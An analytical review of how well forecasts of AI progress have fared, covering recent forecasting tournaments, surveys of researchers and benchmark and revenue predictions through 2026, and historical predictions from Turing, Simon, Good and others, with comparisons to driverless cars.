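In the separate Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on various dangers to humanity answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the first 38 questions to resolve. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

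| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If the outcomes were independent, they would together favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models made all four outcomes more likely, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

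The superforecasters were slow to respond to new results. In the first round, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, even though Google's model reached 50% around the time they answered. Some participants learned from Steinhardt's contest, and one cited the gap between its 12.7% forecast and the 50.3% result as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

Fifteen forecasters on the Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* came much closer, with a median date of November 2025. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, but that result might not have settled the question, which required a publicly available model. Forecasting gets easier as an event approaches, so the Metaculus group showed more skill than the tournament participants only if both groups answered at about the same time.

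Participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, depending on the group, but it cost $7.50. Their forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least 30 times the actual amount.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than members of the public. Individual participants could not beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either.

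### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, about how AI would change over the following year. It had 421 respondents after filtering. The organizers recruited them mainly on X and through AI Digest's newsletter, so they were far from typical. About three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

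The table gives the results from Epoch AI's analysis of the survey. RE-Bench consists of seven machine learning problems, scored so that the code provided at the start gets 0 and a strong human solution gets 1. Cybench consists of problems from professional cybersecurity competitions. Public concern is the share of Americans who called computers or advancing technology the country's most important problem. Respondents could also give an 80% interval, a range they thought 80% likely to contain the result, and the last column gives the share whose interval contained it.

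| Question | Level when forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
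| Public concern | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

On average, 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80%. But everyone forecast the same seven results, so this is much weaker evidence of good calibration than hundreds of independent forecasts would be.

The overall FrontierMath median of 40% was almost exactly right because it combined two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to about 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had responded before the announcement. Epoch AI found that this earlier median was about 30 percentage points too low, and that the median after the announcement was about ten points too high.

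Some of the benchmark results were also hard to measure. Epoch AI based the RE-Bench result on five of the benchmark's seven problems, and stronger models than the one tested might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. Epoch AI raised the recorded OSWorld score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the 86% in the last column may refer to the lower score.

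Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench more than on any other benchmark. Some hadn't extended the trend in past scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because skill at hacking would invite more scrutiny. Forecasters had to predict what companies would publish as well as what models could do.

About half of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting point. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's figure from August 2024, but the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold, so respondents underestimated it even though they were unusually confident that AI would advance quickly.

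Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for biological and similar weapons, where respondents mostly doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI dropped that category.

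### Short and long timelines scored alike

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. Their accuracy scores on the benchmark questions averaged −0.014, compared with +0.059 for the other group (higher is better). The difference is tiny relative to the range of individual scores, about −6 to 2, and chance could easily explain it (p = 0.39).

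Neither group was clearly more accurate, so the result does little to settle their disagreement. A clear win for the people with short timelines would have been some reason to take their predictions for later years more seriously, and a clear loss would have been a reason to doubt them.

One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades. They differ mainly over how well benchmarks measure progress toward human-level AI, so even a perfect forecast of SWE-bench scores wouldn't show which of them is right.

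AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that since respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right, their median forecast of 2030 for human-level AI would naively seem on track. But the same reasoning would support the later dates of the other group, whose benchmark forecasts were just as good.

Several prominent forecasters did well in the survey. Ajeya Cotra came third, even though she had predicted revenue of only about $17 billion. Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project came tenth and 16th. Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 overall, but eighth among the 138 people who answered before o3. A ranking that ignored when people answered would have partly rewarded them for answering late.

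### Forecasts for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest ran a survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion at the end of the year, so its final results were not yet due in late November. Cotra's own forecasts for the year, which she published in January on the blog Planned Obsolescence, can be checked earlier. She listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%.

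In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed all ten. Cotra graded them with a lot of help from two AI models, Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes disagreed.

| Area | Task at about 80% | By mid-August | Task at about 20% | By mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Play a video game like Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
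| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as a named classic | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Ambiguous |

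Cotra's probabilities implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of the year. By mid-August, three easier tasks were done or probably done, and she considered the mathematics paper "beaten in spirit" because AI had proved enough new results. Readers of her post pointed out that AI might still be unable to explain such a proof well enough to publish it. Her original wording required a publishable paper, so it is safer to leave that prediction open.

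She thought AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was furthest ahead, while video and logistics were roughly on track. AI seemed to have every skill needed to organize a birthday party, yet nobody could point to a case where it had done so from start to finish.

Revenue is again ahead of forecasts. Cotra's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 was $110 billion, with a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $105 billion in August, after their revenue had nearly doubled in four months. If it doubled again by December, it would reach about $210 billion, well above her median but below $300 billion.

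The comparison needs some care because Anthropic counts everything customers pay through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its own share. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have become good enough around the end of 2025 to attract many new customers at once. If so, growth could slow again soon unless AI becomes good enough at other kinds of work to do the same.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

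The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, industry and policy specialists, and superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

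The best horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, so the experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months. Doubling every four months, closer to the recent pace, would have given 6.4 hours by December. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast for December and needed to grow only 10% more to reach the experts' forecast.

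Experts thought it 50% likely that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters gave the same probability for 2028. The experts' medians on this question and the first imply a sharp slowdown from 2027, with the doubling time lengthening to between two and a half and just over three years. But medians from separate questions need not be consistent, and some experts may not have worked out what their answers implied.

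The panel's date for AGI depends on a demanding definition. A commercial system would have to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

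The experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. It would reach 50% in the late 2050s if their published quartiles are a good guide. A headline that gave the median as 2050 without the condition would make the experts sound several years more optimistic than they were.

In an earlier round, the organizers described panelists' answers about scenarios for 2030 as the probability of each scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) objected that panelists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match. The two can differ greatly. For example, someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. The institute corrected the wording after titotal joined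 the criticism.

### AI researchers' shifting dates

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines could fully automate every occupation. Most of the dates in the table come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The earlier dates for occupations come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025).

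| Survey | Respondents | Every task: 50% likely by | Every occupation: 50% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for machines that can do every task barely moved in six years, then moved about 18 years earlier in the next two and a half. But in the latest survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks produced a date 56 years later, a difference almost three times the whole shift since 2016. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large. It suggests that many respondents don't have a settled date in mind and that their answers depend heavily on what the wording makes them imagine.

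The latest sample also leaves out many people with relevant knowledge. AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors, and about 10% responded. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found the authors. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old and predated most of the progress in coding agents.

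Sarma and colleagues report a still larger shift on Metaculus, where the expected dates for its "weak" and "strong" versions of AGI moved from about 50 years away to about five years after 2025. They argue that agreement among surveys, prediction platforms and computing models strengthens the case for earlier dates, although individual forecasters sometimes move theirs later. Their argument is reasonable up to a point, but the methods are only partly independent because forecasters see the same model releases and read one another's work, as the tournament participants who cited Steinhardt did.

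Few surveys have directly covered AI improving itself. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers largely agreed that agents would get better at coding, then mathematics, then AI development, until they could work as autonomous AI developers, but disagreed about what would happen after that. The interviews therefore support the order of the early stages in a forecast like AI 2027, but not its account of the takeoff.

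A more recent poll shows how much the definition matters. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. About 26% said recursive self-improvement already existed, and another 21% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined it as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which could then continue with little human involvement. Respondents could answer yes or no in 2026 depending on whether they focused on "helping" or "little human involvement". The sample is small, and nearly 6% of those who answered another question said superintelligence already existed, so some respondents used very loose standards.

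### Which questions forecasters get right

Forecasters have done best on benchmarks where scores were already rising. Their possible error was limited because scores have a ceiling and the best score usually doesn't fall from one year to the next. When SWE-bench Verified stood at 72%, for example, a forecast could be at most 28 points above the current score. On newer benchmarks where models scored close to zero, forecasters had almost no trend to follow and missed sudden jumps, as they did on MATH in 2022 and on FrontierMath before o3.

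Revenue has no such ceiling, and small errors in its growth rate compound. A product that becomes useful enough can also win customers much faster than its test scores rise. Public concern was easier to overestimate because forecasters who spent their time thinking about AI expected other people to start worrying about it too. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters also had poorer data on real-world effects than on benchmarks. Better records of how people use AI could therefore improve these forecasts even if forecasters' judgment stayed the same.

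None of this shows that good short-term forecasters can predict when self-improving systems will arrive. Forecasting a benchmark score mostly requires judging how fast a known measure will rise. To predict when self-improvement will begin, forecasters must also estimate what score would be enough, how much AI would then speed up research, and how quickly research gets harder. One-year benchmark questions give them almost no practice at making these estimates.

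The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly meant to test whether accuracy on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. The organizers found almost no relation between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions and their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Those estimates depend on much more than when AI arrives, so accuracy could still be related to people's forecasts of AI dates. Some of the tournament's next questions, due in 2030, concern those dates more directly. In one, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists.

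In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that by the end of the year the leading AI company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its pace of progress. When easier milestones arrived early, she did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for extreme milestones like this one. She had chosen the easier tasks partly because they were simple to specify, and AI tends to do better on such tasks. Some people she respected had also thought her original probabilities for the extreme milestones were too high.

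The AI Futures Project offers a more direct test, but only one case. Kokotajlo finished in the top tenth of the 2025 survey, but with his inputs, the group's August 2026 model made the acceleration implied by METR's report look very unlikely. If METR's central estimate is right, he seriously misjudged the next stage despite his good record on benchmarks. The 2026 survey includes questions about uplift, so its results will allow the same comparison for many more people.

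## Earlier forecasts of machine intelligence, from the 1950s to the 2010s

People have published predicted dates for human-level or self-improving AI since the 1950s. The recent predictions can't be checked yet, but many of the older dates have passed. The table lists the best-known older predictions, with delays counted to the end of 2026.

| Forecast | What it dated | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
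| Alan Turing, 1950 | A computer that interrogators mistake for a person at least 30% of the time | About 2000 | Met by 2025, about 25 years late |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer as world chess champion | 1967 | Happened in 1997, 30 years late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | An important new theorem from a computer | 1967 | Missed by decades |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed test |
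| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any work a person can | 1980 | Not yet, 46 years late so far |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | A runaway improvement of machines by machines | 1978 | Not yet, 48 years late so far |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | One generation, or roughly the mid-1990s | Not yet, about 30 years late so far |
| Good, 1970 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | 1984 to 2004 | Not yet, 22 years past the end of his range |
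| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil | A computer that passes the Turing test | 2029 | Arguably met in 2025 |
| Kurzweil | The "singularity" | 2045 | Not due |

### Turing's five minutes

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is which. He also made a forecast that was easier to grade than most later forecasts of AI. He believed that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling them apart after five minutes.

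No computer had met Turing's 30% standard by 2000. The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on his imitation game, ended in 2020 without awarding its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants talked for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. GPT-4.5, told to adopt a humanlike persona, was judged to be the human 73% of the time. ELIZA, a simple pattern-matching program from 1966, was judged human 23% of the time, so 30% was a less demanding standard than it sounds.

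*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) calls that standard arbitrary and favors 50%, the rate expected if interrogators were guessing. That may be a better definition of success, but Turing's forecast should still be judged by the number he gave. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed his original instructions more closely, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. They suspect that machines passed other tests because the time limits were short. Their experiment is good evidence that a longer game is harder for a machine to pass, but Turing's forecast was about a five-minute game.

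Turing also expected the computer to need a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes. Ordinary personal computers had that much memory by about 2000. But Llama 3.1, another model that met his 30% standard in 2025, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6,500 times as much space at 16 bits each. Turing was about right on when the hardware he described would arrive, but he greatly underestimated how much memory the task would need. Today's forecasters also find this kind of threshold the hardest to estimate.

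### Simon, Newell and Minsky

Simon and Newell made their predictions in a banquet address in November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Besides the three in the table, they predicted that within ten years most psychological theories would be expressed in terms of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes their evidence. Their own program could prove theorems, another could tell the letter O from A, and a few could play rudimentary chess. They admitted that such programs were still very few, but they thought they had found the general method people use on problems with no fixed procedure, and they expected quick progress from there.

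Many early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without bringing general intelligence noticeably closer. A staged forecast can fail in this way when one milestone arrives but does not lead to the next.

The year after Deep Blue's victory, a professor asked Simon where he had published the chess prediction. In their exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That assessment is very generous, since the chess prediction was for ten years and took forty to come true.

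Herbert Simon's best-known prediction is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually cite a 1965 book for it, but Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, traced it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough physical work, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services. He distinguished between the jobs machines could do and the jobs it would be profitable to give them. His prediction about what machines could do failed by a wide margin, but he had not predicted that everyone would be out of work by 1980.

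Minsky may not have made his most famous prediction. In 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article is unreliable. It calls Turing "Ronald" and describes the robot Shakey hurrying between offices, when according to one of its builders Darrach never saw it move. A careful grader should leave the quotation out. Minsky's undisputed forecasts allowed more time but also failed. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", but they had not done so when he died in 2016.

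### The first dates for self-improvement

The mathematician I. J. Good was predicting dates for recursive self-improvement before 1960, and in 1962 he made a forecast in stages. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, for many times the money, one with that of a human baby. They would educate the second machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a better one. At that point there would be "an explosive development in science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

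In 1959, I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain was about 20 years away, or around 1979. In his 1965 article, the one later writers cite most, he said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected one in 1994, about 15 years later than his 1959 guess.

All of those dates were wrong, but whether Good's 1965 argument is right doesn't depend on when the first such machine arrives. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at every such activity will design better machines than people can. The missed dates show that Good was wrong about how hard the lizard and the baby would be, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the cycle of machines designing better machines would sustain itself once it started.

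Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This is the only old forecast of its kind whose window is still open and closes soon. The window is 25 years wide, so a correct forecast would deserve less credit than a narrower one. If he had spread his probability evenly across the window, about five-sixths of it would have fallen on years that have already passed.

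Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on self-improving AI, made bolder forecasts. Keenable counts three of his dated predictions as missed, including one from 1999 that was really about molecular nanotechnology. These misses are reasons to distrust his early dates, but his later argument that superhuman AI would be dangerous doesn't depend on those dates.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the singularity, when machine intelligence would far exceed humanity's, would come in 2045. GPT-4.5 passed a version of the test with five-minute conversations in 2025, four years before his deadline. The 2029 prediction is still open if the test requires expert judges and hours of conversation.

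### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Famous predictions are a biased sample, so researchers have tried to collect all they could find. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the middle of any range. He and Kaj Sotala then tested two popular theories about such dates.

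One theory was that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. It fit the predictions poorly, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other theory was that forecasters always put AI about 20 years away, which is close enough to matter but too far off for a wrong prediction to embarrass them soon. It fit better, since 34 of the 95 predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. In 1959, Good guessed that AI was 20 years away, and his guesses in 1962 and 1970 were 16 and 24 years.

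The most quoted finding in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model, so Kurzweil, Good and three others counted as experts in some entries and non-experts in others.

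Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecasters' occupations. The table combines his percentages with median dates from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on general AI.

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
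| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups did differ, in some cases by decades, though the last two medians come from only six people each. Part of the cluster remains, mostly among the people most enthusiastic about the idea. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* but maintained that experts are still poor at predicting when AI will arrive, because they disagree widely and many have already been wrong.

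Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed had about the same time horizons as the rest, and took this as a sign that recent forecasters were repeating old errors. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a correct forecast of "in twenty years" would match the failed predictions on this measure too.

Some recent forecasts are still close to the habitual "twenty years." In the latest surveys, AI researchers' median date for AI that can do every task was 18 years ahead, and the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional median for AGI was 24 years ahead. But the researchers' median was 45 years ahead in 2016, so their current forecast does not look like mere habit. The AI Futures Project's dates, one to a few years ahead, are much nearer than the older forecasts that clustered around twenty years.

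### How common the early optimism was

Muehlhauser read histories of the field and many of the original texts. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that a few prominent scientists had made the wildest forecasts without persuading most of their colleagues. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". He expected little from simulated networks of neurons for a decade or two, but thought they had promise in the long run. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, responded to Minsky's bets about what computers would eventually do by asking, "how long do we have to wait?"

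Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists answered the first survey, in 1972, on when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. Even this more cautious group was mostly too early, because nearly three in five chose a period that had ended by 2022.

Muehlhauser presents all this as an impression. Most early papers included no predicted dates, and skeptics may have had less reason than optimists to write their views down. The surviving predictions also come from a narrow set of people, since 46 of the 65 in the cleaned collection came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, or one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

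The same selection affects later forecasts. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* argues that experts' dates are probably decades too early, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to work on AI. Selection also affects who speaks publicly. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly ten years later than public statements by similar people. Forecasts in interviews and essays are therefore likely to be earlier than those of the field as a whole.

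Skeptics were sometimes wrong too. Muehlhauser found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI largely correct and impressive in hindsight, but Keenable lists Dreyfus among the few who were too pessimistic, in his case about chess.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the nearest thing to a staged AI forecast that has mostly run its course. In 2014, the engineering body SAE International published levels of automation far more precise than any that AI forecasters had for agents.

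| Level | What the car does | When the public got it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road | Common by the late 2010s |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions, but the driver must take over on request | A few models from 2021 |
| 4 | Needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions | Taxis near Phoenix from 2020, in several large American cities by 2026 |
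| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Not yet |

In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. By 2017, Google's spin-off Waymo was giving rides to some members of the public, but with someone in the driver's seat in case anything went wrong. Rides without that person came about three years later than Brin had predicted, which is a fairly small error for a technology forecast.

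The forecasts about scale did much worse. In 2016, John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, expected most Lyft rides to be autonomous by 2021 and private car ownership to be nearly over by 2025. Elon Musk forecast a million robotaxis for 2020. When his company, Tesla, later launched a robotaxi service in Austin, it put safety drivers in the cars, although he had said the service would run unsupervised. The forecasts came true a few years late in the weak sense that some driverless cars carry passengers, but the predicted scale is still far off.

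The levels also didn't arrive in order. Waymo's Level 4 taxis were carrying passengers before carmakers had sold many Level 3 cars. A car that hands control back to a driver who has stopped paying attention is in some ways harder to make safe than one that stays within a few well-mapped suburbs. AI forecasters who expect coding to be fully automated before research taste is automated at all could be wrong about the order in the same way.

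A technology can perform well in a demonstration years before it is reliable enough to offer as a service. Suppose a car has a 99.9% chance of driving each mile without help. It will complete a ten-mile trip without help 99% of the time, which is enough to impress a journalist riding in it. But 1,000 such cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would together need help 200 times a day. AI agents have the same problem if they can complete long tasks 50% of the time but only short tasks 80% of the time.

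The comparison is too pessimistic about software in one respect. A programmer can test an agent's code before using it and discard what fails, whereas nobody can undo a crash. The comparison is therefore a better guide to how long people will keep supervising agents than to how soon agents will be useful.

### From too soon to too late

These errors are easier to compare as ratios of predicted time to actual time than in years. Simon and Newell allowed 10 years for chess and it took 40, a pace of 0.25 on the measure the AI Futures Project uses for its scenario. Turing's forecast allowed 50 years and took 75, a pace of 0.67.

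Forecasters began to underestimate test scores only recently. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress. According to Planned Obsolescence, most experts then underestimated language models in both 2022 and 2023, most strikingly on the MATH test.

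Early forecasters were mostly dating human-level machines, while recent ones were predicting next year's score on an existing test, so comparing them does not establish that forecasters have gone from too optimistic to too pessimistic. Accuracy also varies by task. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts for particular tasks with the years in which AI did them. AI wrote simple Python programs in 2021, five years before the forecast date, but could not yet fold laundry as well as people, a task forecast for mid-2021.

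Forecasting next year's benchmark score is easier for reasons that Armstrong and Sotala described before anyone made such forecasts for language models. Experts judge well when they repeat a task, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts. All of these conditions can hold for someone forecasting benchmarks, but none held for Good, who had no series of measurements to extend and whose deadlines were too far off to teach him much. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also found models more reliable than expert judgment, though a model helps less when its thresholds are themselves judgments.

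The other large difference is funding. Early AI depended heavily on a few government funders, and several cut their support when the first results disappointed them in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. While that spending lasts, it makes steady progress more likely, because much of the recent progress has come from what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind", the predictable product of money and labor. They contrast grind with insight, whose timing nobody knows how to predict. If turning a good agent into a good researcher requires new ideas, larger budgets will help less than they did in raising test scores.

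The final stages of these forecasts are hardly better defined than they were in 1960. "Any work that a man can do" is about as hard to test as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Forecasters also still have an interest in the answer. A friend of Turing's recalled that Turing meant his paper partly as "propaganda", to make people take intelligent machines seriously. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, said in 1982 that when funding was scarce, researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Today's companies are raising far more money on the strength of their forecasts.

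### Whether past failures predict present ones

Earlier failures alone don't show that a new forecast is probably wrong, because every forecast that is too early must fail before the event happens. People often argue that experts are probably wrong about human-level AI now because they have wrongly promised it for seventy years. A skeptic could have made the same argument about chess in 1996, after thirty years of failed predictions, and about Turing's game in 2020, after seventy years without a convincing pass, when both records were about to end.

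The old failures are also weak evidence for choosing between the views people hold today. Good's date of 1978 would have been wrong whether human-level AI arrived in 2028 or 2128. The failures show that clever, well-informed people can be wrong by decades about the last stages even when they are right that human-level AI is possible, which is a reason to forecast wide ranges more than late dates.

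It is still possible to give the record some weight. Treat each of the seventy years from 1957 to 2026 as a failed attempt at human-level AI, and suppose we know nothing else. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives the chance of success within the next m years after n failures:

`m / (n + m + 1)`

For the four years to the end of 2030, the chance is 4/75, or about 5%. Suppose the evidence from 2026, such as long time horizons and faster research at Anthropic, is ten times as likely if human-level AI arrives by the end of 2030 as if it doesn't. The chance rises to about 36%. If the evidence is only three times as likely, the chance rises to about 14%.

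The rule treats every year as having had the same chance, which is a poor assumption for a field that now has vastly more computing power and money than it had in 1957. But starting from a low probability means that anyone who expects self-improving AI by 2030 has to say which new evidence justifies a higher one. Today's forecasters can cite much better measurements than the handful of programs Simon and Newell pointed to, though few of these measurements cover the stages that the early forecasters got most badly wrong.
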